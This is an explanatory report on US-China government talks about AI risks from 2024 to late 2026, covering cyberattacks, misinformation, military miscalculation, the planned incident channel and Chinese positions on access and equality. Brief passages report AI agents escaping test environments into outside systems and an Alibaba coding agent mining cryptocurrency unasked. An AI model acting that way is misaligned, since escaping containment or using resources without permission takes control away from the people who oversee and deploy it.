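# AI-enabled cyberattacks, misinformation and military miscalculation in US-China security talks

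## The three risks and the official talks up to December 2026

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 their governments opened official talks on its risks. Companies in both countries build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and both armed forces are adopting AI. The two governments openly compete to lead in AI. They also trade heavily, spy on each other and prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, so an accident or misuse of AI in one country could do serious damage in the other.

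Three risks recur in the debate about what the talks should cover: AI-enabled cyberattacks, mass misinformation and military miscalculation. By early December 2026, the public record of the talks consisted of only two confirmed working sessions, one in 2024 and one in 2026, plus a few summit statements, a speech and some remarks to the press.

### The three risks

A cyberattack breaks into a computer system or sabotages it. The worry is that AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws faster, and lets people without those skills do it too. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, could do much of an intruder's work.

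Some capable models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter them, and the maker cannot withdraw them afterwards. Possible attackers therefore include non-state actors such as criminal gangs. Having more possible attackers makes attribution harder, because investigators must find out who carried out an attack and whether a government ordered it. A wrong attribution can lead a state to retaliate against the wrong country.

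Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. AI can produce convincing text, images, sound and video cheaply and in bulk, so false content could spread faster than anyone can correct it. The concern between governments is mostly about influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to shape opinion in another country. Chinese officials also speak of cognitive warfare, their term for hostile efforts to shape how a population thinks.

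Miscalculation is a step towards war that one side takes because it has misread the other's actions or intentions. Commanders now use decision-support systems, software that sorts information or suggests options but leaves the decision to people. In a crisis, a faulty or hasty suggestion could contribute to such a misreading. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a Chinese scholar's warning that other countries might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cyberattacks and misinformation can also lead to miscalculation, since a nervous government might misread a break-in to a military network or a forged video of a strike.

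The standard diplomatic remedy for misreading is the confidence-building measure, a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that lowers the risk without limiting anyone's weapons. Nearly everything the two governments have agreed about AI so far is of this kind. Experts and former officials from the two countries also meet unofficially in Track II dialogues, where they can try out ideas but cannot bind either government.

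### Geneva, 2024

Official talks on AI began under President Joe Biden, who met President Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two leaders affirmed that experts from their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese participants included people from the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; and the Communist Party's office for foreign affairs.

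Each government published its own summary of the meeting, known as a readout. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. The Chinese government described the meeting as the first of an inter-governmental dialogue on AI and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. According to SecurityWeek, the American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side protested against US restrictions. The meeting ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, China-US Focus noted, though both governments said they were satisfied to have exchanged views.

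The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the dialogue. The National Security Council, the president's security staff, led the talks for the United States together with the State Department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes this as a sign that the US government saw the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk. On the same reading, the Chinese government treated it more like the two countries' earlier climate talks, as a technical discussion that also helped to steady the whole relationship. This is a commentator's interpretation, but it fits the readouts, and the difference in purpose persisted when the talks resumed.

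Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, where they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks had no second session before Biden left office.

### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* describes an interview at the time in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading the race. He said the plan was to write in American best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept that as a description of a dialogue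 between equals.

The first working session took place four months later, on 20 September in New York, during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. On 16 September, Bessent had said that the United States was open to discussing risks that the two countries share (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Bessent led the American side of the consultations, and He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic and trade relations with the United States, led the Chinese side.

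Little is public about what they discussed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese description of the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is close to what both governments had written after Geneva. In the American press, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported one concrete detail, that Bessent concentrated that weekend on creating a channel for AI incidents.

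China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the New York session was the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A 2024 readout had already announced a first meeting, so the Chinese government counts the 2026 talks as a new series that began in New York.

Security staff and diplomats led for the United States in 2024, but the 2026 talks were between a finance minister and a trade negotiator. Of the three risks, cyberattacks are the closest to Bessent's work. In the May interview he said that the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to make sure that they patched their vulnerabilities ahead of a jump in what AI models could do. Influence operations and military decisions are much further from his job, and from He's. The arrangement may still have helped to get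 the talks started, since senior officials were already meeting regularly for trade consultations. Handling AI and tariffs together also means that a dispute over one can hold up the other.

### The Washington texts of September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own statement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short passages on AI from both.

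| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

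The passages are so similar that officials probably worked from a common draft. The largest difference is the name for the technology. Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. There is no mention of this agreement in the Chinese text, which uses "AI" throughout. So does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin published the same day by Xinhua, the state news agency. The public record does not explain the discrepancy. Xi may have accepted the term in conversation while Chinese officials kept to the usual one in writing, or the White House may have overstated the point.

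AI Dialogue is the plainer name, but both names probably refer to the same range of topics, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers generally use the term for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, and a forum limited to such systems might not cover today's hacking tools and forged videos.

The American and Chinese dates differ by one preposition, so a session in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments call the coming session the "next" exchange, which implies that they count New York as the first.

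Neither passage defines a risk or an incident, or names an official or agency to run the dialogue. Berkowitz pointed out at once that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice one government would give the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps and added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. There is also no schedule beyond November. Vague first agreements are normal in diplomacy, and officials may have settled more in private.

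AI was also a small part of the summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists it alongside tariff reductions on about $30 billion of goods, a two-month extension of the trade truce, coal purchases, controls on fentanyl ingredients and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The reporter found no major breakthroughs in any of these areas. Trump said during the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

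The Chinese government sounded warmer on 28 September, when it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). That wording emphasises developing the technology as much as containing its dangers, which helps explain why the September texts mention "benefits" alongside "risks".

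### November 2026

The fullest American account of the dialogue is Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, and the Treasury released the prepared text the same day. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the dialogue's purposes as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstanding between the two systems. Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they check powerful models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command", a phrase quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

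Bessent described the incident channel a little more precisely than the September texts did. He said either country would use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. On this description, the warning comes from the country whose model has gone wrong, and the channel is not meant for a government that has suffered an attack and wants to know who did it. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up the channel but gave no sign that it was already working.

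It is unclear how far the Chinese government shares this agenda. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary listed neither pre-release testing nor human authority over decisions as topics for the talks. Both may well have come up in New York, but until a Chinese official confirms them, they are only topics the American side expects to discuss. In the same speech, Bessent told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

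Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted an hour and came amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the technology's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of strategic stability. The readout does not connect that plan with AI and mentions neither the AI Dialogue nor the incident channel.

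The American account came a day later, when Bessent, back from Shenzhen, told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported from Reuters. This is narrower than the Chinese sentence, in which Xi spoke of AI in general. It is also looser, because Xi's word was "control", while an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might meet a standard of involvement. Both accounts may be loose descriptions of what the leaders agreed. Nobody has published a text, and by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

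BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese readout mentions no such agreement, so the claim is best left aside unless an official text confirms it.

Both governments had promised another session in November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had not announced a date, and the Shenzhen readout two days later did not mention the session. By early December, there appears to have been no announcement or news report that it took place. Governments sometimes hold working-level talks without publicity, so it may have happened quietly, but both had publicised the New York session within days. Officials may instead count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised session. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government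 has described it that way since, and an hour shared with trade, Iran and Taiwan would leave little time to compare methods of testing models.

Public evidence shows only one meeting of the AI Dialogue, held in New York before the dialogue was named. The next chance to learn more was a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, expected in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### How far the official wording covers the three risks

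The text that the two governments published about the AI Dialogue in September does not mention cyberattacks or misinformation. Neither do the AI sentence in the Shenzhen readout and the passages of Bessent's November speech that the press reported. The documents refer instead to "risks", "incidents" and "safety".

Cyberattacks come closest to an implicit mention. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network, that would presumably be a serious incident involving one country's models, so the channel would cover it. The channel is much less suited to attacks that people carry out on purpose with the help of AI, because a government that had ordered one would not report it. The Shenzhen readout praises cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud, but lists it as police work, with drug control and the return of illegal immigrants, well apart from the sentence on AI.

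Misinformation has no similar place in the official talks. An influence operation is deliberate, not a malfunction, and those behind it would deny it. The closest official reference to deliberate abuse is the US complaint in Geneva in 2024 about misuse of AI by China.

Of the three risks, military miscalculation has the strongest case for being on the agenda. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstanding, and the leaders' reported understanding on military decisions directly concerns this risk. However, much of the practical work seems to take place outside the dialogue, under the memorandum between the two militaries.

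The reasons the texts are so general can only be inferred. General wording lets either side raise whatever it likes. It also avoids an argument over blame, which a clause on state hacking or covert propaganda would start immediately because each government accuses the other of both. The drawback is that the two governments have endorsed a shared concern about AI without having to show that they mean the same dangers.

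## The case for joint measures against a few shared dangers

Supporters of narrow cooperation expect the United States and China to keep competing in AI, but want the two governments to act together against a few dangers. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes a modest proposal of this kind. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and make them safer. The two sides would not trade concessions or aim for a treaty, or even for shared norms.

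The view gained support in Washington in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior Trump officials had openly mocked AI safety before then, so the American side had not wanted a dialogue.

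Bessent's argument for talks allows the United States and China to keep competing in AI without slowing down. In May, while the two delegations in Beijing discussed how to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, he called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance", The Daily Signal reported. In September he said the United States was open to discussing shared risks and also aimed at "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", meaning a split into two separate AI worlds, Curi and Caputo reported. After the New York session he said he wanted a shared view of "common goals and common threats", according to *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026).

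### The argument

Some AI harms can reach both countries regardless of who built the model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that people can misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) gives the examples of an individual who engineers a dangerous pathogen or launches autonomous cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Trade can also spread the damage. A cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic, according to two scholars cited in MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026).

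Singer expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Mythos soon. The gap in general ability has narrowed since then. Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores after a September release, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Those scores do not measure hacking directly, but they suggest that withholding one American model would help only for a limited time. Some AI-enabled crimes, however, may threaten only one of the two countries. A pathogen could spread to both, but a gang that extorts money from American hospitals may never attack a Chinese network.

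Deterrence also works poorly against accidents and non-state actors. The threat of retaliation can deter a government, but nobody chooses to have an accident, and a criminal gang may be hard to find and own little that a state can strike. R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries worry about non-state actors using AI for biological weapons and hacking. He thinks this concern gives them a reason to talk even though they do not trust each other.

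A recent accident shows that nationality may matter little once a model misbehaves. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the agent with help from a Chinese model, but because that model was open-weight, no government had to cooperate. The weakness of deterrence is a reason to look for other tools, and joint measures are only one of them. Police work and better defences can also reduce these dangers.

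The third step concerns the danger that one government mistakes another's AI failure for an attack. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that officials might have little time or information to tell the two apart. A prompt explanation would cause the sender some embarrassment and perhaps reveal something about its technology, but retaliation against a country that had not attacked could start a war. A warning may therefore be worth sending even if such a mistake is unlikely. However, a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the recipient may doubt the warning, which would make it less useful.

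Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the AI Dialogue and the incident channel as limited confidence-building measures. They would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power, and they include no enforcement or verification. This makes them easy to accept, but neither government can use them to check what the other says.

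Finally, talks might show American officials what their Chinese counterparts know and fear. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", Chow reported. She added that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Thorbecke (2026) also wants visibility in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, but for reassurance, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless acceleration. The two purposes conflict, because a Chinese official who had read Chu's remarks would have good reason to say less.

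As an example of what talks can reveal, Edelman says people in Beijing now say AI is moving faster than even their own government can follow. Some of this can be learned without diplomacy. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to the company's own.

### What unofficial talks have achieved

Much of the evidence that the two countries' experts can discuss these subjects comes from Track II dialogues. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began one on AI and security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two teams met in neutral countries, with funding from two foundations, and continued through the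 pandemic, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

Their most tangible products are what Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* calls "parallel glossaries" of AI terms. If the two governments want to report AI "incidents" to each other, each needs to know what the other means by the word. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions let the teams map "where our risk perceptions actually diverge".

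Edelman defends the format on the grounds that serving officials have no time for long dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outside experts for that work. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and has also served in government, says that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before a later one makes sudden progress. If he is right, failure is hard to recognise, because any unproductive meeting could precede a breakthrough.

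The influence of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks on governments is harder to establish. MacCarthy and Schonander credit them with helping to prepare for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024, which Hass called "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different agendas. Brookings also lists the experts' agreement on human control of nuclear decisions as a result of the talks, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The order of events is consistent with influence, but MacCarthy and Schonander say that both governments favoured this restraint for their own reasons and negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

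Other unofficial contacts address some of the same subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that former officials and experts discussed semiconductors, among other subjects, at the eighth round of a separate dialogue in October 2025. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants in Beijing in August 2026 for a "Track 1.5" dialogue, which mixes official and unofficial talks, with AI on the agenda.

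Three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), also spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, they say they found a basis for structured dialogue. They argue that making common cause on AI risks is a strategic choice and "not a concession", and that others would otherwise set the rules without American input. They do not report what any Chinese official told them, so their account is better evidence that they had access than that Chinese officials agreed with them.

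### Where supporters disagree

Supporters of joint measures differ on which dangers to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander list hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Hass thought in July that threats to infrastructure were drawing the most attention. Xiao sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would start there. Xiao also includes AI-generated disinformation and fraud, which the American lists mostly omit.

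Kelly and his co-authors put loss of control first. This is a situation in which people can no longer reliably oversee or correct an advanced system. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, agreed before the September session and also urged the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Neither government seems likely to take up that proposal. Curi and Caputo reported that the Trump administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down, and that China's foreign ministry had also pushed back against them.

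The supporters are closer to agreement on American chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander want a separate forum for the subject, and Singer rejects any deal that would trade chips for safety promises. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the New York talks left the controls out. Even when they are off the agenda, the controls can determine whether a meeting takes place. Xiao does not ask Washington to lift them, but says progress would be easier if neither side imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

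Open-weight models are the hardest to keep from non-state actors, and almost all Chinese models are open-weight. Bessent expected the talks to cover them. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint work on making them more secure but oppose using the talks to press China to restrict them, partly because the US government encourages such models too. An evaluation they cite found that one Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Unless the two sides find a way to secure models after release, any plan to keep dangerous abilities from criminals will have a large gap.

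Another question is who should take part. MacCarthy and Schonander want government technical experts, alongside officials senior enough to match whoever China sends. Singer wants the US government to work closely with the companies, which know their models best but have their own interests. Xiao thinks scientists need safe venues, perhaps in third countries, where they can speak frankly without putting later travel at risk. Kyle Chan of Brookings stresses official backing, which gives Chinese experts a "green light from the top", as China Daily reported. These demands are compatible in principle, but the New York session led by Bessent and He met at most the demand for official backing.

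### Two objections

Critics worry that sharing safety knowledge will improve the rival's models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said a channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft, according to Semafor. Singer's answer is to limit what each side shares. Experts could compare how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, but would not reveal specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

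That answer works well for general testing methods, many of which are already public. It works less well for alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, which MacCarthy and Schonander also want to discuss. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but also a better product and a better military tool. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This reduces the risk of helping a rival, but experts will learn little if they exchange only public information.

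The other objection is that talks confer prestige without producing results, since leaders can look responsible by announcing a dialogue at a summit, whatever happens next. The Geneva talks support this objection. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and follow up.

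Hass replies that Geneva failed for lack of preparation, which diplomats can correct. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea as evidence that narrow, scheduled meetings can last when both sides see value in them. It is uncertain whether both see value in talks on AI. The AI Dialogue has had only one confirmed session, which is not yet enough to refute the critics. But a fruitless meeting does little harm unless a government gives something up to hold it, for example by delaying sanctions it would otherwise impose.

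### The facts on which the case depends

The case for joint measures depends on whether people whom neither government controls could acquire dangerous capabilities, and whether their attacks or accidents would threaten both countries. It also depends on a real chance that officials would mistake an AI failure for an attack, and would believe the other government's warning that it was not one. Joint measures would help much less if defences could contain the damage or if the governments would not believe each other.

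Chinese officials must also care enough about the same dangers to discuss them candidly. Xiao conceded in September that the Chinese government had not yet set out a public agenda for the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, expects cooperation to be necessary in the long run, but he called China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety "low" in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. The modest exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander propose require no such commitments, but experts must be able to share useful safety methods without giving away much of their country's technical advantage.

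## The Chinese government's case for equal terms, human control and state authority

The Chinese government had published no agenda for the dialogue, so outsiders had to piece together its position from speeches, press briefings and interviews. Four points recur in them: people must keep control of AI, each government should regulate it at home, countries should have fair access to the technology, and the United States should deal with China as an equal.

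On 19 May 2026, days after Trump left Beijing, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries, as major AI powers, needed to work together on both developing and governing AI, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). An arrangement that made AI safer by holding back China's AI industry would meet only the governance half of that aim.

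### Human control and the authority of the state

In Shenzhen, Xi repeated a call he had made in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for AI to remain under human control. According to Xiao, Xi also used the July speech to urge countries to set up laws and systems for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Human control in this sense is largely a job for governments, which monitor AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, and it covers much more than an officer approving a strike.

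ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) lists several practical reasons for Chinese officials to worry about AI. The e-commerce company Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked. In March 2026 the government warned that a popular AI agent could leak data, and banned state workers from using it. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped from a test environment. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement.

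In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered in Shenzhen on the day he met Trump, Xi (2026) called AI an engine of growth and encouraged its "broad application", so these positions do not amount to a call to slow down. The Chinese practice of releasing open-weight models is also in some tension with human control.

The principle that each state governs AI on its own territory comes up less often in statements about the bilateral talks, but it is better established in China's wider diplomacy. Under the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, companies and others that supply AI abroad should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws.

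An essay of 13 September by Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, shows more clearly what the principle means in practice. Chen accused "hostile forces" of using AI-generated content to spread political rumours and said that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons, ChinaTechNews reported. He proposed mostly domestic remedies, such as better tools for assessing AI risks and published guidelines for preventing them. He promised more international cooperation, especially with developing countries, but did not mention talks with the United States. For Chen, AI safety evidently includes protecting the Communist Party's political order, which American officials would not accept as a shared goal.

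State authority also explains why Bessent's plan to spread American AI practices and values was bound to cause disagreement. The Fudan researchers, who do not speak for the government, saw it as an attempt to embed those values in global norms before other countries had settled their own. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, told business leaders that a uniform approach would not work for economies with different histories, cultures and levels of development. He was discussing economic cooperation, but the same reasoning would rule out a single American model for regulating AI.

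### Access and equality

The most persuasive argument for linking safety to access concerns hacking. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes how Chinese official opinion changed after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. Officials first dismissed the warnings as American hype or a pretext for keeping the model from China. Later, they began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Companies with access to such a model can find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them, while those without access have to wait, so a restriction that makes Americans safer could leave China less safe.

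This reasoning works well for defensive tools but is weaker for advanced chips, which a country can use to build weapons and hacking tools as well as defences.

Officials usually make the point about access in general terms. In Shenzhen, Xi called for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on innovation and did not name the United States. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, was blunter in an interview with Newsweek. He urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and AI hegemonism, Xiao notes.

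The dispute over the H200, an advanced but not top-tier AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, shows how access and equality are connected. Around the time of the May summit, the US government approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. American rules issued in January required the seller to pay part of the revenue to the US government and to route the chips through the United States for testing. Fudan's researchers say these terms increased Chinese fears of tampering or a backdoor, a hidden way into the chips. They add that accepting the terms could look like recognising American authority over the supply chain. They conclude that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access to the market.

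The Chinese government wants equal terms partly for status. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their new relationship rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". It also wants to avoid bargaining from a weaker position. ChinaTechNews observes that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it believes it is behind. If two countries agree on rules while one is ahead, the rules can preserve that lead, as a joint freeze on more capable models would.

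Bessent said the United States could hold the talks because it was ahead, and called the Chinese "substantially behind us". The Fudan researchers nonetheless argue that the American side had acknowledged China for the first time as a competitor on an equal footing, which is a generous interpretation given Bessent's remarks.

Officials made these points on separate occasions, but they form a coherent argument. A government cannot be confident of controlling AI at home if it depends on chips that a rival can withhold or tamper with, so its authority at home requires access to chips. It will also hesitate to accept limits written by a stronger rival, so it wants equal terms before it agrees to any. Human control is the easiest part for the United States to accept because it does not require the Americans to give up technology or status. That may be why the two countries' leaders have agreed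 most on this point.

### Technical talks through a trade channel

Xiao writes that the Chinese government has "consistently called for substantive technical engagement" instead of politicised discussions. Such engagement would let specialists compare tests and definitions without first settling arguments over sanctions or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and China's commerce ministry defends it as standard industry practice. Xiao adds that experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings, so the main obstacles are political.

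The word "consistently" is hard to accept, however. ChinaTechNews reported that the 2024 talks failed partly because the American side wanted to focus on technical matters while the Chinese side preferred a broader discussion. In 2026 it was again American officials who wanted a joint working group of people with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) also reported that the American side had asked to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks.

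The Chinese government may have changed its mind after 2024, as its companies caught up and accidents accumulated. The two sides may also mean different things by "technical". American officials seem to want detailed discussion of what models can do. Xiao contrasts technical talks with politicised ones, which suggests that the Chinese side mainly wants discussion without accusations.

Even a willing Chinese government might struggle to hold such talks. Seth Center, the former State Department official who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, complained that China's "scripted" diplomacy did not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so American officials have trouble knowing whom to negotiate with. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the party might be ready to create a "leading group" on AI. Such committees, often chaired by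 Xi, centralise decisions across agencies.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) said that trade negotiators were chosen for the AI talks because they already had a stable channel that they used often. It predicted that this choice would shift the talks towards trade questions, including export controls. That should suit the Chinese government, which regards access to chips as part of the subject.

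The drawback is that AI has to compete for attention with everything else the negotiators discuss. In the commerce ministry's account of the New York consultations, reported by Global Times, the spokesperson He Yadong listed tariff reductions, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of earlier trade arrangements, but spent only one sentence on the AI session. According to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought AI might require coordination among several departments. He suggested that the two governments name those responsible and arrange regular meetings between officials and technical experts. If the New York talks left out chip controls, as Stanciuc reported, the Chinese side accepted this drawback without getting the main benefit.

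### Disagreements among Chinese writers

Fudan and Tsinghua are state universities, and their scholars rarely contradict official policy outright, but they disagree about what should come first. A paper from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy proposes to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". Sun, who works at the same centre, also separates chips, computing power and export controls from shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. This separation would let officials keep discussing cyberattacks during a quarrel over chips. Fudan's researchers instead describe the chip issue as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. By that test, each new American restriction would be evidence that the United States was not serious.

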